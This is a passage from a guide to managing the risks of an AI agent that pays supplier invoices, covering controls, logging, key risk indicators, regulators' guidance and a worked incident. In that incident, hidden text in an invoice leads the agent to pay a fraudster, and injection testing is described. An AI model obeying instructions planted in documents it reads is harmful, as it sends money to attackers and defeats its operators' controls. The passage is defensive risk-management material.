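| 3 | Pay up to £50,000 | Not applicable; any increase needs a new assessment |

The first stage shows how well the agent handles ordinary invoices but gives little evidence about fraud. If one invoice in 2,000 contains hostile text, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 invoices in that stage did. The company should therefore also require tests against adaptive injection attacks before the agent can pay anyone.

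### Insurance for agent losses

A company's existing insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure covers generative AI in general, so it doesn't show how often agents cause losses or what an insurer should charge to cover them.

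Insurance might not cover the loss from the doctored invoice. A computer-fraud policy may require that an outsider broke into a system, and an employee-fraud policy may require a dishonest employee, but here the company's own agent made the payment with valid access. The company should ask the insurer to state in writing whether it would cover this case, and whether it would cover a payment that the agent gets wrong without any fraud.

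The payout also depends on the excess, the part of each loss that the customer pays. With an excess of £50,000, the policy would pay nothing towards a typical £40,000 fraud but could pay towards 20 such frauds if the insurer treats them as a single event. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*, a companion to NIST's main guidance, advise companies to decide how much risk to transfer by looking at their risk capacity, the most they can endure. They add that good risk management can make cyber insurance easier to get and may lower the premium.

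### ARC's control levels

GovTech's ARC framework links each risk to recommended controls and sorts them into three levels. Khoo and colleagues define the levels by how much freedom an organisation has to change or omit a control. The examples come from GovTech's list of controls for agents that make transactions, but their placement in the levels is illustrative.

| Level | What the organisation must do | Possible example |
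|---|---|---|
| 0, cardinal | Adopt the control as it stands | Keep payment credentials away from the agent and use a separate service to authenticate |
| 1, standard | Adopt the control or adapt it meaningfully | Require a person to validate high-impact transactions, with the company defining "high-impact" |
| 2, best practice | Consider the control, especially for high-risk systems | Run fraud detection on the agent's own decisions |

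A small company can use the levels to decide which controls to adopt first. The levels don't measure how well a control works, so a company could adopt every cardinal control and still have too much risk.

### Acceptance of the residual risk

Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk even after an organisation has applied several controls. Two common reasons are that a control may have a weakness, such as a filter that recognises only past attacks, and that two capabilities may together create a new risk.

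Suppose the finance director sets a tolerance for each of the invoice agent's rows of up to £5,000 a year for the average loss and up to £250,000 for a bad case. The check on payments to new accounts reduces the average loss from prompt manipulation to £1,600. The bad case is still too high, because 20 identical invoices could cost £800,000 and the agent's general limit of £500,000 a day is itself above the tolerance.

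The company therefore adds a separate limit of £80,000 a day on payments to accounts it has used for less than 60 days. Even if nobody looks at the payments from Friday morning to Monday morning, the loss is at most £240,000. The head of accounts payable can now accept the residual risk.

If no reasonable control had been enough, the finance director might have adjusted the risk tolerance. Quinn and colleagues allow limited adjustments after a discussion with decision-makers, and the result can also guide the owners of other systems with the same problem.

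A risk acceptance needs an end date, because its assumptions will become outdated. NIST's sample wording for the status field is "risk accepted pending review", followed by the date of a committee meeting. The linked record should also list who accepted the risk, the estimated loss and the controls the estimate relies on.

### The inventory of agents

OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of every agent, including pilots, that records each agent's owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The agent identifier links this inventory to the register, so staff can compare the two each month after checking the inventory against the agents that are running.

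If an agent has no rows in the risk register, the inventory should record whether someone assessed it and found it harmless or nobody has assessed it. When the company retires an agent, the owner of each row naming it should close the row only after confirming that every connected system refuses the agent's credentials. A second copy of the invoice agent for a French subsidiary needs its own identifier because it has different suppliers and possibly different permissions.

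### Changes that reopen a row

A yearly review is too slow for an agent that can gain a new action in an afternoon. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gets new tools, data access, autonomy or a new place to run. A company that keeps a risk register can turn this advice into a list of review triggers.

| Change | Example | What the owner checks again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model. | Injection tests and performance on past invoices |
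| Tool | The payment connector can now issue refunds. | Combinations with every existing tool |
| Permission | The agent joins a group that can read payroll. | Who can reach the new data through the agent |
| Data source | The agent starts to read suppliers' websites. | Who can write the text, and what it could make the agent do |
| Autonomy | The approval limit rises to £75,000. | The typical loss and the bad case |
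| Incident or near miss | A clerk stops a false payment just in time. | Every row that relies on the same control |

OpenAI's definition of an incident includes a failure that could plausibly have caused an unauthorised effect, so near misses count.

The owner can reopen a row without a full reassessment by changing the status to "under review", repeating the relevant checks and recording that the score still holds. If each review took a week, staff would be tempted to describe every change as minor. The company can keep the work manageable by automatically running a standard set of past invoices and attacks after each change.

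### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurement that warns when a risk is nearing its limit, while a performance indicator shows how well a control is working. Quinn and colleagues describe how a performance indicator, such as the number of business applications without proven backups, can inform a key risk indicator of the whole organisation's exposure.

The limits below are samples for a company with 40,000 invoices a year.

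| Threat | Indicator | Data source | Sample limit | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised task execution | Record edits that match no task | Supplier database and task list | 2 a month | A task as vague as "keep records tidy" matches almost any edit. |
| Prompt manipulation | Invoices in which staff confirm hostile text | Filter log and staff reports | 7 a month | If the filter misses a new kind of attack, the figure stays low. |
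| Agent spoofing | Payment requests in the agent's name with no matching tool call | Payment system's log and harness's log | 0 | An attacker on the agent's server can create matching records. |
| Privilege escalation | Permissions missing from the linked record | Connected systems and linked record | 0 | Someone may add the permission to the record without a review. |
| Unintended workflow chaining | Purchase orders with payments that are each below £50,000 but total more, without approval | Payment system | 0 | A buyer may divide the purchase between several orders. |

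If one invoice in 2,000 is hostile, the company would expect fewer than two a month, so seven would suggest a campaign. Staff will start to ignore an indicator with a limit of zero unless they can quickly dismiss false alarms, such as those caused by a late log entry.

Indicators can be leading or lagging. A rise in hostile invoices is a leading indicator because it can come before any loss, while an unapproved set of split payments is a lagging indicator because the company has already spent the money. Under the NIST guidance, a breach of a leading indicator's limit can wait for the next regular report, but a breach of a lagging indicator's limit means the risk has exceeded the tolerance, so the people concerned should hear about it sooner.

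### Logs that connect a person to an effect

To investigate a payment, staff need to trace it from the person who authorised the work to the money that left the bank. OpenAI's minimum log covers the person or system that started the work, the agent, the task, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result.

| Link | Entry for one payment | Where the entry comes from |
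|---|---|---|
| Person | Head of accounts payable | Authorisation server |
| Agent | FIN-AGENT-01, with its model and software version | Harness |
| Task | Task 4471: pay 312 listed invoices | Authorisation server |
| Action | Schedule £8,400 to a named supplier | Harness and payment system |
| Decision | Allowed: approved supplier, below the limit | Payment system |
| Effect | £8,400 left the bank on Tuesday | Bank statement |

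Every log entry, at least up to the payment system, has to include the task number, which the payment system can link to the bank's reference. The action and the effect need separate entries because the bank may reject a payment that the agent scheduled successfully. If the log recorded only the action, staff might believe the supplier had received the money.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario without these connections, in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records and the outcome is wrong. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action. Because each sees only part of the work and the logs are fragmented, investigators struggle to find which component or design choice caused the error.

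Suppose the company divided the invoice agent's work in this way and then paid £7,900 to the wrong supplier. The retrieval agent's log shows 40 purchase-order searches in the same minute. The planning agent's log has an instruction to pay "the matched order", and the execution agent's log shows that it paid the account it was given. Without a shared task number, nobody can tell which search led to the payment. The search may have returned the wrong order, the planner may have chosen the wrong one from a correct list, or the two agents may have mixed up two invoices, and each fault needs a different repair.

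Running the task again may not reveal the cause, because agents can act differently on identical prompts. A shared number narrows the search, and a record of what each agent received and passed on narrows it further. Even then, the log may show that the planner chose the wrong order but not why.

Investigators also need logs they can trust. The agencies recommend giving AI agents no write access to the logs and having a person review any request to delete them. They acknowledge that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs with a lot of repetition. The company should therefore test whether staff can trace a payment in a reasonable time.

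### From system registers to the enterprise register

Finance, IT and each subsidiary may all have rows about agents. Quinn and colleagues describe three steps for combining such registers.

1. Aggregation puts all the rows in one place. Each keeps a label for its origin, so row 7 in the finance register might become FIN-7.
2. Normalisation gives the rows the same columns and scales. If one register uses "high" and another uses 1 for the same priority, staff map one to the other.
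3. Analysis merges similar risks, removes entries that are really weaknesses or audit findings, and resolves differences in treatment.

A row that reads "the agent's logs are incomplete" would fail the third step, because it describes a weakness without an event or a loss. If one subsidiary reduces a risk that another accepts, the combined register can list the two responses in separate rows or in one. The difference may be reasonable, but someone should find out why it exists.

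For the combined likelihood and impact, the guidance suggests a three-point estimate. The lowest value is the best case, the highest is the worst case, and the mean of the others is the most likely. Suppose three subsidiaries each have an invoice agent, with average losses of £1,600, £2,400 and £5,000 a year. The three-point estimate gives £2,400 as the most likely loss, which describes a typical agent. But the enterprise as a whole should expect to lose £9,000 a year, so its register should record the sum.

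A sum can still understate the bad case. If all three agents use the same model, one hidden instruction could misdirect them all on the same day, so the combined row should list what the agents share.

The enterprise risk profile gives senior leaders a short ranked list of the most important entries in the enterprise register. A listed company that must disclose its risks every quarter needs to update this profile every quarter, and the registers below it at least as often.

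### What the board sees

The invoice agent alone would probably not be reported to the board, but its fraud risks are reported as part of payment fraud. Before any new response, prompt manipulation and agent spoofing together cost an average of £36,000 a year. The payment check reduces the annual cost of prompt manipulation to £1,600. If short-lived credentials reduce thefts to one every 100 years, the cost of agent spoofing falls to £4,000 a year, for a total of £5,600.

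The profile entry below adapts the columns of NIST's specimen, with invented figures for the rest of the company.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Pay suppliers the right amount on time |
| Risk | Fraudsters obtain payments by deceiving staff or through the invoice agent |
| Last assessment | £90,000 a year on average, including £36,000 through the agent |
| Current assessment | £60,000 a year on average, including £5,600 through the agent |
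| Bad case through the agent | £240,000 over a weekend |
| Current response | Approval for new accounts; daily limits; short-lived credentials |
| Proposed response | The same limits for the agent that pays travel expenses |
| Owner | Finance director |

The board needs to know the bad case as well as the average, but not how a prompt injection works. It should also hear about any proposal to give the agent more autonomy before the change takes effect.

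### What regulators expect

Official guidance on agents is mostly voluntary, and much of it is written for banks. Under Singapore's IMDA framework, organisations should assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life and help its users act responsibly. In GovTech's ARC, Khoo and colleagues recommend a simple form on which developers declare the system's capabilities, relevant risks and controls, for a central team to validate and audit. The register and its linked records would supply most of the information for this form.

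The main US guidance on banks' models excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly issued this guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which took effect on 17 April 2026. For the models it covers, it calls for an inventory, adequate documentation and clear responsibilities.

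The same footnote says that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for anything outside the guidance, which includes agents. SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework that covers AI agents. The OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the technology, including ordinary AI. The framework's 16 components include a documented purpose, human oversight, testing, auditability and internal audit. The strength of controls depends on the possible consequences, so a simple agent that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

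The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. This is consistent with recording the invoice agent's frauds under payment fraud. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. A bank would still be wise to prepare for the questions the framework suggests.

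*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The OCC said in April that it and two other federal regulators planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents (The Daily Record, 2026).

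### One incident, from detection to a new score

Suppose the invoice agent has been running for six months with the new controls. The vendor of its payment connector then updates the existing "schedule payment" action with an option to pay accounts that aren't in the supplier records. The company blocks new actions until someone reviews them, but the block doesn't apply to a new option in an existing action. The checks on new accounts don't apply either, because they cover only accounts in the supplier records.

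| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The connector update takes effect, and nobody reopens the row. |
| Day 10, 14:10 | Hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to pay £18,600 to a fraudster's account. |
| Day 11, 09:00 | A daily finance report lists a payment to an unknown account. |
| 09:20 | The head of accounts payable stops the agent. |
| 09:25 | IT security cancels its credentials and confirms that the payment system refuses a test request. |
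| 09:40 | Staff find a second false payment, for £11,200, still waiting to leave the bank, and cancel it. |
| 10:30 | The company asks the bank to recall the first payment and later recovers £6,600. |
| Day 12 | Investigators trace the task number to the invoice and find three more with similar hidden text. |
| Day 15 | The payment system now refuses accounts outside the supplier records, whatever the agent requests. |
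| Day 16 | The agent restarts with a £1,000 limit. |

OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It bases severity on both the harm done and the harm that was still possible. The company lost £12,000, but until Day 11 the agent could have sent up to £500,000 a day to unknown accounts, so the incident was serious.

Two of the indicators gave no warning. The spoofing indicator stayed at zero because the real agent made the payment. The filter missed all four hostile invoices, and the total was below the limit of seven a month even after staff found them.

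The old estimate put the chance of a successful fraud at 0.04 a year, or about 2% in six months. The owner should check the assumptions before attributing one fraud to bad luck. Four hostile invoices in such a short time suggest that the assumed 20 a year is too low, so the owner doubles it to 40. Testers then send the agent 50 reworded versions of the hidden text, and three succeed, which raises the estimated success rate from 2% to 6%.

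With a check that still stops 90% of frauds, the new likelihood is 40 × 6% × 10%, or 0.24 a year. At £40,000 per fraud, the average loss is £9,600 a year, above the tolerance of £5,000, so the earlier acceptance no longer holds.

The company adds a one-day hold on payments to accounts less than 60 days old, so the daily report arrives before the money leaves. If the hold stops half the remaining frauds, the average loss falls to £4,800. But three successes in 50 tests are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 17%, so the average loss could be between £800 and £13,600. Because part of that range exceeds the tolerance, the head of accounts payable refers the decision to the finance director.

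| Field | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2 (0.04 a year) | 3 (0.12 a year) |
| Impact | 3 (£40,000) | 3 (£40,000) |
| Exposure | 5 (£1,600 a year) | 6 (£4,800 a year) |
| Response added | None | Refuse accounts outside the supplier records; hold payments to new accounts for a day; review new options in existing actions |
| Residual risk | A clerk may approve a false change. | The same, and staff may overlook a false payment during the hold. |
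| Status | Open; accepted by the head of accounts payable until the yearly review | Open; accepted by the finance director for three months, with 300 more injection tests due before then |
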